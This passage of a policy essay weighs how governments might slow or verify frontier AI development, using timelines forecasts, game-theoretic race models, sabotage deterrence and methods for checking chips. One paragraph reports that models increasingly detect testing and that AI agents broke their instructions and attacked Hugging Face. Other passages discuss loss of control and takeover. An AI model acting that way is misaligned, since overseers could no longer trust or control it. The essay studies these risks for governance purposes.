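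Restriction also creates single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on a few approved models, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s. And if someone steals a model's weights, a society that relied on keeping them secret has no other protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover. They would put most defences where attacks happen, not inside the AI model. The same request for a persuasive email could come from someone selling shoes or someone stealing passwords, and the model has no way to distinguish them. An email filter can still catch the fraud. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer used AI. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including one that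 inspectors haven't found.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions can gain only a few months, because openly available models are never far behind the best ones. They regard testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They also point out that for years automated tools have been better than unaided humans at finding software flaws. Anyone could download those tools, and defenders used them to repair their systems. Security was worse in the early years of the internet, when teenagers brought down major websites before defences improved.

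The programme's proponents acknowledge its weak point, which is that governments have invested far too little in resilience. Building resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and companies to work together for years, whereas a president can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order. If governments can't manage ordinary investment in defence, following this advice may lead to non-stop development without the resilience.

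The argument is still persuasive about misuse, at least where defenders can get the same tools as attackers and act on what they find. It is less persuasive about loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that misread its instructions would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July understood their instructions and broke them, so good behaviour in minor tasks is weak evidence of good behaviour in important ones.

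Slow adoption may not give much protection either. Automated AI research happens inside a few companies, and it can speed up even if hospitals and banks don't change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that limiting access might help contain a superintelligence, and that spreading powerful open models might make one harder to control. They advise governments to promote open models cautiously for now and to be ready to change course.

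Some people who reject both a halt and pacing still support early-warning systems, duties to report failures, protection for whistleblowers and more international cooperation. Much of what they recommend would help whichever side turns out to be right, and a coordination body that did this work could have their backing.

### Limits on chips, power, money and consent

Even a determined government could not guarantee that development would continue at its present speed. Chips are already so scarce that companies bid against one another for them. Electricity is another constraint, since power stations and transmission lines often take longer to build than the data centres they supply.

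Money may run short sooner. Dylan Patel and Dwarkesh Patel expect total investment in AI to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade. They discuss whether so much borrowing could raise interest rates worldwide, bankrupt countries that gain little from AI and crash the shares of companies outside the industry. If investors lost confidence, development might slow abruptly, but this wouldn't make anyone safer, because no one would have agreed on inspections or extra safety research and someone else could still buy the chips.

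Public consent is also uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) contrasts markets that valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June with a public worried about what the company was building. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. Most such laws concern particular uses of AI and would not stop a company from training a larger model. A serious accident could change that quickly, and a hurried law might be much cruder than one that governments had prepared in advance.

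The physical limits would matter less if AI could improve mainly through better software. In what forecasters call a software-only singularity, AI systems would find more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips, the improved systems would find still better ones, and years of progress would take place in months. A shortage of power stations might then come too late to slow that progress.

Narayanan doubts that progress can avoid depending on the outside world so easily. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he argues that self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions before they can learn from their failures, and that many people don't want to be the test subjects. This is a good reason to expect slow progress in jobs that involve the physical world or the public. It applies less to AI research, much of which takes place on computers.

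### How much time non-stop development might leave

In November 2026 several forecasters decided that superintelligence was closer than they had thought, mainly because of a report by METR, whose staff had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

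In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large from AI by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely to arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they urgently want one.

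Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind for similar reasons and because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still thinks there is too little evidence for a software-only singularity.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Time left from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | About a year |
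| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027 | One to three years |
| Ege Erdil | About a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation | About two years in one case out of five; otherwise perhaps more than a decade |

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, admits that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts now say it may arrive as soon as 2027. Forecasts that move by several years within a few months could move back, and these rely heavily on one estimate about one company. But governments can't assume that the forecasts are wrong in the direction they would prefer.

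The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more alarmed, and puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is well above every acceptable risk in Jones's table for people with a γ of 2 or 3, even if AI doubled their lifespans.

If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, superintelligence could arrive before the UN's scientific panel finishes its first term in February 2029. Even Intelsat took two years to reach an interim agreement. Within a year, the four powers could probably set up an incident channel and agree on some common tests, but they could hardly build an inspectorate with trained staff and access to one another's data centres. Erdil's median date would leave time for all of this, and he thinks it is too early to pause.

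Erdil discussed the question in late November with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), both thought that society needed a plan in either case, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty was going to be necessary.

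## Whether rivals have reason to agree and to keep an agreement

Friendlier relations would make a treaty easier to negotiate, but neither the United States nor China would sign one that it expected to lose from, or keep one if it could gain more by cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when countries would keep an agreement.

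### A game between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 60 from useful AI that improves slowly. If only one races, it gets 100 because it wins a large military and economic lead, and the other gets 20. If both race, neither gains much of a lead and both spend heavily, so each gets 50. A catastrophe gives each of them −1,000, whoever caused it.

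The value a state can expect therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If both states hold back and the risk is 1%, each expects 0.99 × 60 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 49.4. The table gives the results for two sets of beliefs about the danger. All the numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

| What the state does | Payoff without a catastrophe | Risk, high-risk case | Expected payoff, high-risk case | Risk, low-risk case | Expected payoff, low-risk case |
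|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 60 | 1% | 49.4 | 1% | 49.4 |
| Races alone | 100 | 10% | −10 | 2% | 78 |
| Holds back while its rival races | 20 | 10% | −82 | 2% | −0.4 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 50 | 12% | −76 | 4% | 8 |

In the high-risk case, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, since 49.4 is far better than −10. If it expects its rival to race, it should race as well, because −76 is slightly better than −82. In this trust dilemma, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each state believes about the other.

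A state should hold back even if it has little trust in its rival, as long as it sees more than about a 9% chance that the rival will hold back too. Racing against a rival that would have held back leaves a state 59.4 points worse off than holding back would, while holding back against a rival that races leaves it only 6 points worse off than racing would.

In the low-risk case, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 78 points instead of 49.4 if its rival holds back, and 8 instead of −0.4 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 8 each, although each would get 49.4 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a state that was certain its rival would keep an agreement would still gain 28.6 points by breaking it.

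A penalty for cheating could make restraint the better choice again. If a common body detected cheating half the time, the penalty would have to be more than twice 28.6, or about 57. If it detected nine cases in ten, about 32 would be enough. If it detected only one in ten, the penalty would have to be about 286, and no government would believe a threat that large. Even 57 is a lot, since shared restraint is worth only 60 to each state before subtracting the risk.

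The kind of body the four powers need depends on how dangerous an AI race is and whether the United States and China recognize the danger. If racing is very dangerous and both know it, a body that shares evidence and gives each some assurance about what the other is doing might be enough. If racing looks fairly safe, the body also needs inspectors and heavy penalties.

Repetition can partly replace a penalty for cheating. If the two states faced the low-risk game every year, and one breach ended restraint for good, a state that cheated would gain 28.6 points once and then lose 41.4 in every later year. Many ordinary agreements survive for this reason. But repetition gives no protection if the first successful breach produces a lead so large that the other state can never respond, which is what governments fear from superintelligence.

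### When the two sides disagree about the danger

The payoffs before risk are the same in both cases, so only beliefs about danger explain the difference. With everything else unchanged, a chance of catastrophe above about 4.6% is enough to make racing alone no longer worthwhile. Experts disagree about the risk by far more than that. Christiano's estimate for an all-out race is 50%, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that further research might show the risk of catastrophic misalignment to be zero.

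One optimistic government is enough to start a race. If Washington believes the low estimates and Beijing the high ones, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing knows this and races too, although it expects −76 and would much rather have an agreement. Each government understands the other and acts reasonably given what it believes.

This gives the UN's scientific panel a use beyond informing the public. If its findings brought both governments closer to the same high estimate of the risk, they could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma without any change to the proposed treaty. Reassuring findings would do the opposite, so even accurate findings might make an agreement harder to reach, though the world would also need it less if the risk were low.

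### How much care to take in a race

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the precipice* (2013), doesn't give teams the option of holding back from the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that several teams are already competing to build the first powerful AI, and study how careful each will be.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

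If there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is:

1 − μ/(en)

It falls to zero once μ is at least as large as en. More teams and more enmity raise the risk. A higher μ lowers it, because skill then matters more to the result and cutting corners matters less. The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster when μ is 2:

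| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between two teams with some information, halving the enmity cuts the risk by almost half. This is a reason for diplomacy even if it never produces a treaty. Going from two teams to five raises the risk more than any other change in the table, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which a joint laboratory would accomplish.

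More surprisingly, in the model it is safest for teams to know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners because it has little chance otherwise, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Beyond that, more information usually adds to the danger, but not always. When enmity is low and skill matters little, for example, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's strength than only their own.

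That complicates the design of an inspectorate, since inspectors would tell each state more about the others. But the teams in the model have no agreement to check, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. A sensible compromise would be for the body to report whether members were keeping to the limits but reveal as little as possible about how close each was to its next breakthrough.

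### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, let each state choose to stay out of the race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman start from these assumptions and argue that a race is too dangerous to want, for three reasons.

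The first danger of a race is war. A superintelligence that could defeat any army could probably also disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what was coming, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work for something so large. Its rivals might also hold off if they thought they could still win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

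The second reason is that researchers could lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general. But a lead becomes decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up or interfere, and such fast improvement also gives researchers the least time to work out how to keep control. The third reason is that whoever controlled the system could overpower their own government as easily as a foreign one. In a fast, secret race, American democratic institutions would have little chance to prevent that.

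Katzke and Futerman therefore see a trust dilemma. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did and contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. Verification could then be far from perfect, and the two states would hardly need penalties, because neither would gain from a breach.

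They also show how a careful government could still end up racing. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% sure it could control it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers no better than losing control. By its own estimate, going ahead carries a 10% chance of disaster and holding back carries a 20% chance, so it goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the decision.

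Arms control treaties are rare, which is odd if verification need only be moderately good. Katzke and Futerman borrow an explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security, and for many weapons no level of monitoring does both. AI in general looks like a bad candidate for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. But Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to recognise, since it would need the very largest data centres.

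The conclusion follows well enough from the assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to explain how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But governments may never face such a clear choice. A company usually has to decide whether to train its next model, which will be somewhat better than the last and probably safe. Each of those decisions looks like the low-risk game, in which going ahead is in each player's interest, and a long enough series of them could lead to superintelligence without anyone having chosen to race for it.

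A superintelligence project also seems harder to recognize now than it did in 2024, when one could imagine it as a separate national effort like the Manhattan Project. By late 2026, AI companies were automating their research with the same models they sold to ordinary customers.

### What a lead is worth

In the game, a state that races alone gets five times as much as the one it leaves behind. Events in December 2026 showed that even a modest lead can matter for security. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, have restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods.

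The weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public, and they do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged those responsible for the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

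Washington could therefore plan its defences before the public knew anything was wrong. If a Chinese laboratory had found the weaknesses first and told only its own government, Beijing would have had that time instead, and could have said nothing. The NSA believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). A state that falls behind may thus lose secrets it has already sent.

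The same discovery suggests that some leads are short. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and in their statement they warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This objection to one country stopping alone has less force against an agreement that the adversary also keeps, although a human mathematician could still find the weaknesses.

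The leader does not get all the benefit, either. Now that the companies and the government have given a public warning, anyone, including China, can move to stronger encryption. When everybody shares a flaw, a state can use its lead to attack others or to help everyone repair the damage, but it may not be able to do both for long.

### Rivals who compare their gains

In the game, each state cares only about its own payoff, but real rivals also care about the gap between them, because a richer or better-armed rival can threaten them later. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American commentator recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the Cold War superpowers took over ten years to work towards cooperation on nuclear weapons. The counterpart answered that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". A state may distrust an agreement that benefits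 both sides if it expects to end up weaker than its rival.

Suppose states think like this, and each subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, except in a catastrophe, where the payoff stays at −1,000. In the high-risk case, a state would then hold back only if it saw about a 43% chance or more that its rival would too, compared with 9% before. The threshold rises because being left behind is now much worse, while the danger of racing is the same.

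### Companies, latecomers and unequal partners

Companies, not states, build most frontier AI. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the race between the United States and China largely a fiction. On this view, the real race is mostly among companies based in the United States, and some people who warn about China stand to profit from the warning.

If that is right, two governments could both prefer restraint and still end up in a race. A company that wins keeps much of the profit, but in a catastrophe it cannot lose more than it is worth, so it has reason to accept more risk than its country would. A government that signed an agreement would first have to restrain its own companies, which might be easier than restraining a foreign power because it can regulate those companies.

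The division between companies and states is also becoming less clear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which argues that the United States should consider holding back for its own security, cites the American military's awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. It says the government may become more closely involved with AI companies. So China has reason to treat American companies' progress as progress by the United States, whoever owns the models.

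More players make trust harder. If a state believes that each of three others has a 70% chance of holding back, and that they decide independently, the chance that all three hold back is only about 34%. In the high-risk case, that would still be enough for the state to hold back if it cared only about its own payoff, but not if it also cared how its payoff compared with its rivals'.

The four parties are also in unequal positions. Europe and Japan would probably be left behind whether the United States or China won the AI race, and they would suffer as much as anyone in a catastrophe. They therefore have a strong interest in an agreement, but they can offer little restraint of their own in exchange. As American allies, they might do better if the United States won than if China did, which gives Beijing a reason to doubt that they would be neutral members of a common body.

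The inequality between the United States and China matters most. If both stop where they are, the United States keeps its lead. Suppose shared restraint is worth 80 to the United States and 40 to China, instead of 60 to each. In the low-risk case, if the body detects half of all cheating, a penalty of about 18 would deter the United States from cheating, but China's would have to be about 97. Dividing the benefits unequally would by itself make the treaty much less stable.

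### Using trade to get a deal

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", meaning limits on trade that would hold China back, to get a deal that slows both countries.

In the game, such a threat lowers what China can expect to gain from racing, but it works only if it is conditional. If China loses access to American chips whether it races or holds back, the loss makes China poorer but gives it no reason to hold back. Amodei's plan has this weakness because it keeps the chip controls in place. The threat would need to come with a promise to ease the controls for as long as China kept the agreement.

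China could answer with threats of its own. The Japan Times (2025) reported that when the Trump administration imposed triple-digit tariffs and banned an Nvidia chip in the spring of 2025, China restricted exports of minerals and magnets that American factories needed. Washington allowed sales of the chip again three months after the ban. A trade threat can therefore be expensive to carry out, and Beijing may expect Washington to back down.

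Retaliation could also be useful. In the low-risk case the United States is tempted to cheat too, so China needs a way to punish it, and might be able to do so by withholding minerals. An agreement in which each side could hurt the other would probably last longer than one that relied on American goodwill.

The American threat to withhold chips weakens as China learns to make its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China was trying to build its own AI supply chain long before the United States restricted chip sales, and that the Chinese government has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's products. If the threat ever produces a deal, it is more likely to do so soon, before either government has the tools to verify one.

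Some American experts doubt that China would keep an agreement. A former State Department arms control specialist, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, rates the Chinese government's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low. Neither China nor the United States has yet signed a binding agreement to limit frontier AI, so this view is untested. If it is correct, the United States would need better verification and heavier penalties, but China's willingness would also depend on what the agreement offered it.

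Threats also do not resolve the original complaint about being kept permanently in second place. A government under pressure might accept that position for a few years while preparing to break the agreement later. A common ceiling on capability would remove the complaint, because China could keep working until it reached the same level as the United States. Americans who value the lead for its own sake would object to China catching up, and their government would have to decide whether it wanted the lead more than the agreement.

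### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal would change states' incentives without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into domination. If every state knows this, none should try to dominate the others through AI. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

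Sabotage could start with a covert operation that spoils a training run and escalate to a missile strike on a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. They want governments to tell each other in advance which activities would provoke sabotage and how it would escalate. They most want to deter fully automated AI research, which could turn a small lead into a huge one.

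Critics at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. The game's results support this. Suppose that in the low-risk case saboteurs stop half of all secret races, and a state they stop returns to shared restraint. A state that races in secret can then expect 63.7, compared with 49.4 if it doesn't. Sabotage would deter it only if being stopped left it with less than about 21, so the attack or its consequences would have to do lasting harm.

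Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't prevent every attempt. A state under threat would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the work, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know what it intended. These arguments are plausible, but they show only how sabotage could delay superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to deterrence, also expresses doubt that it could stop progress for good.

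### Could each side see enough, and act in time?

A state can sabotage only a project it knows about. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack needlessly. Or it might watch chips and data centres but miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models, surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

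Arnold also doubts that spies could follow work spread across so many laboratories. They would struggle to prove that they were only monitoring a rival, because information about the rival's progress may also help their own state catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race. They argue that states would misread each other's progress with or without a doctrine of deterrence, and that MAIM at least calls for more transparency. The first point is fair, but the second is an important concession, because reliable transparency is hard to get from spying alone. They accept that only the more minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

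The same uncertainty could lead to war. If each government thinks its rival will attack once it gets close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. A country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leading countries or stealing their models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

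Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total domination is the aggressive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They think agreed steps of escalation would make that sabotage less dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States, as the leader, should reduce the danger by visibly giving up the option of overwhelming its rivals. They would then have less reason to attack, provided they believed it. At times in the Cold War, the United States put stability ahead of the capacity to win when shaping its nuclear forces. Such restraint would protect the United States itself from a ruinous war, so it need not be a favour to China.

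Timing is an even harder problem. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that automated AI research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. Wildeford is sceptical of the scheme for other reasons in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two were probably only months apart.

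Even if the process takes months, governments may not agree on when it has begun. Companies have been handing their research over to AI gradually, so an outside observer would have seen no obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need exact limits. Their example is that no rival has brought down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response. But a blackout is easy to notice, while a company that hands the last part of its research over to AI might look much the same from outside as it did the week before.

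Hendrycks and Khoja expect fear of sabotage to push governments towards accepting inspectors, since a state that can prove it isn't trying to gain dominance is less likely to be attacked. The same fear could also push governments to protect their data centres so well that cyberattacks no longer worked, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would then depend on missiles alone.

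## Whether a breach could be detected

A government would want to know what inspectors could find before it gave up an AI race in exchange for inspections. The penalty for cheating must also be harsher if inspectors are less likely to detect it.

To check a halt or a pacing agreement, each side would have to know where the other's chips are, what they are running, and what research the other's scientists are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) examines these problems under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. It concludes that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious work, perhaps sooner. Detailed rules for AI weapons would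 still be hard to check.

### Why chips are easier to check than ideas

Chips are easier to monitor than training data or algorithms, because a chip can only be in one place at a time and few companies can make a good one. Data and algorithms can be copied, so even if a laboratory shows an inspector that it has deleted a file, it can hardly prove that nobody kept a copy.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Harack and colleagues note that an outsider with a lot of data about how a data centre uses its hardware still struggles to tell one kind of work from another, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Research is even harder to detect, because a better training method may begin as an idea in someone's head and need only a few chips for its first test.

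In all three checks, a state can't prove to inspectors that it has no data centres beyond the ones it has shown them. This problem is more manageable for chips than for ideas, because inspectors can compare the chips they find with a known total. If factories have delivered a million chips to a country and inspectors have counted 980,000, at most 20,000 are hidden, unless the country also has a secret factory.

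*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared models came from the declared code and data, that those models have the required properties, that known data centres are doing no unreported work, and that no large data centre or network of chips is missing from the declarations. The fourth task is necessary because a state could pass the first three checks and still be cheating with undeclared chips.

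### Finding the chips

A coordination body could start with production records to learn how many advanced chips exist and who received them, and then follow each chip from owner to owner. The chip companies and the governments that regulate them would have to consent, including China for the chips it makes itself. The companies would reveal their customers and sales, but nothing about anyone's AI models. Governments could begin tracking new chips now, but many older ones are already in use untracked. The best graphics cards for video games are also nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and including them would greatly increase the number of chips to follow.

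A registration rule would also require owners to declare where their chips are. MIRI's draft treaty would require this for clusters of more than 16 H100s. Registration depends more on laws and officials than on new technology. Each government would have to agree to share its register, and armed forces would probably resist because the register could help an enemy target their data centres. Harack and colleagues suggest sealing inspected chips inside shipping containers, which an army could move freely while sensors confirmed that nobody had tampered with them. They call the idea highly speculative.

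A register is only useful if someone can find what is missing from it. Satellites can photograph large construction sites, cooling equipment and new power lines, and electricity data can show unusual demand. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper, compares ten ways of detecting unauthorised training or data centres and sorts them by how much cooperation they need. National technical means, such as satellites, need little or none from the suspected state. They are available today and reveal none of that state's secrets beyond what its rivals can already see.

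Satellite images don't show which chips are in a building or what they are doing. Small sites are also easy to overlook. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them, with their servers and cooling, need somewhat more than a megawatt, which is not unusual for a factory. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state could not reliably verify another state's compliance with rules on AI development without that state's cooperation.

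### Inspecting the data centre

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, compare them with the register and examine how they are connected. The host government and the owner would both have to let them in. This would require no new technology, but the body would need to recruit people who understand the equipment and negotiate what they could see.

Inspections could reveal a lot that a state wants to keep secret. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would learn how his security services worked and that foreign powers would use this against him. A state can therefore have a reason to block an inspection even if it is following the rule being checked. Governments could make access easier by keeping AI data centres away from secret military sites.

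Ordinary repairs also complicate inspection, because AI chips often fail and operators want to replace them quickly. Having an inspector watch every repair slows the data centre down, but after an unwatched repair the inspectors can no longer be sure that the hardware is what they approved.

### Checking a workload without seeing its secrets

Inspectors who count chips still don't know what the chips are computing. They could read the developer's code and data, but those are exactly what a rival would like to steal. Harack and colleagues propose a way for the two sides to check the work without either learning the other's secrets:

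1. While the chips work, trusted hardware produces cryptographic commitments to the code, data and results. A commitment is a short string that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them.
2. The developer later sends the actual files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, and then run the other state's tests on them.
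4. Both states learn whether the work passed. The neutral centre deletes the files.

A developer that sent false files would fail at the third step because the files would not match the commitments. The other state can also keep its tests secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

The main technical problem is making the commitments trustworthy. Some recent AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is using it and can prove which code ran. Adding new verification features to chips would take years and require the help of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China might well suspect that an American chip was also reporting other information.

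The alternative is to put separate devices around the chips. A network tap records the data passing between them. Power meters can help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place, and a small trusted cluster repeats samples of the work to check that the results match. These devices can use older, simpler chips that both sides can inspect. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both kinds of hardware until researchers make substantial progress.

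Engineers were testing some of these methods in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so the exercise is more credible than a vendor's demonstration. But training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips, and a method that works on one rack may be too slow or expensive at that scale.

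Trust in the equipment also depends on who designed it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. It finds that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Joint work could start before any treaty, since neither government would have to accept a limit to test equipment such as a power meter.

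AI agents that use the internet or other outside tools may be a more lasting problem. The scheme works when all the data and code stay inside a sealed system. Harack and colleagues warn that outside tools let a model bring in and send out information, which may make verification impossible in some cases. This was a minor limitation in 2025. Companies now hand much of their research to agents, so it could affect some of the work that most needs checking unless the agreement also restricts what those agents connect to.

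### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Whistleblowers can report all three kinds of breach, including secret research that uses few chips. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. A state would have to consent to a formal programme and protect the people who used it, although an employee might speak to a foreign government without permission. A programme can expose fairly little secret information if it limits reports to breaches and keeps them confidential.

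It is hard to predict how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are to the project. An engineer who told a rival power about a secret national programme might be prosecuted for espionage, and many would see the report as a betrayal. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, but a well-prepared group can tell the same lie. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues point out that governments could abuse them.

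Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without anyone's consent, but a coordination body would find that evidence hard to use, because an agency that reveals how it learned something may lose the source. Harack and colleagues regard evidence from people as a useful check on other methods, but too unreliable to be the only way of verifying an agreement.

| Method | What it can show | Who must consent | Cost in secrecy | Readiness |
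|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production records | How many chips exist and who received them | Chipmakers and their governments | Customers and sales | Could start now for new chips |
| Registration | Where declared chips are | The state that registers them | Locations, including military ones | Needs laws and officials |
| Satellite and power data | Large or unusual sites | Nobody, for satellites | Little | In use now |
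| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building and how they connect | The host state and the owner | High without strict limits | Needs trained staff and agreed access |
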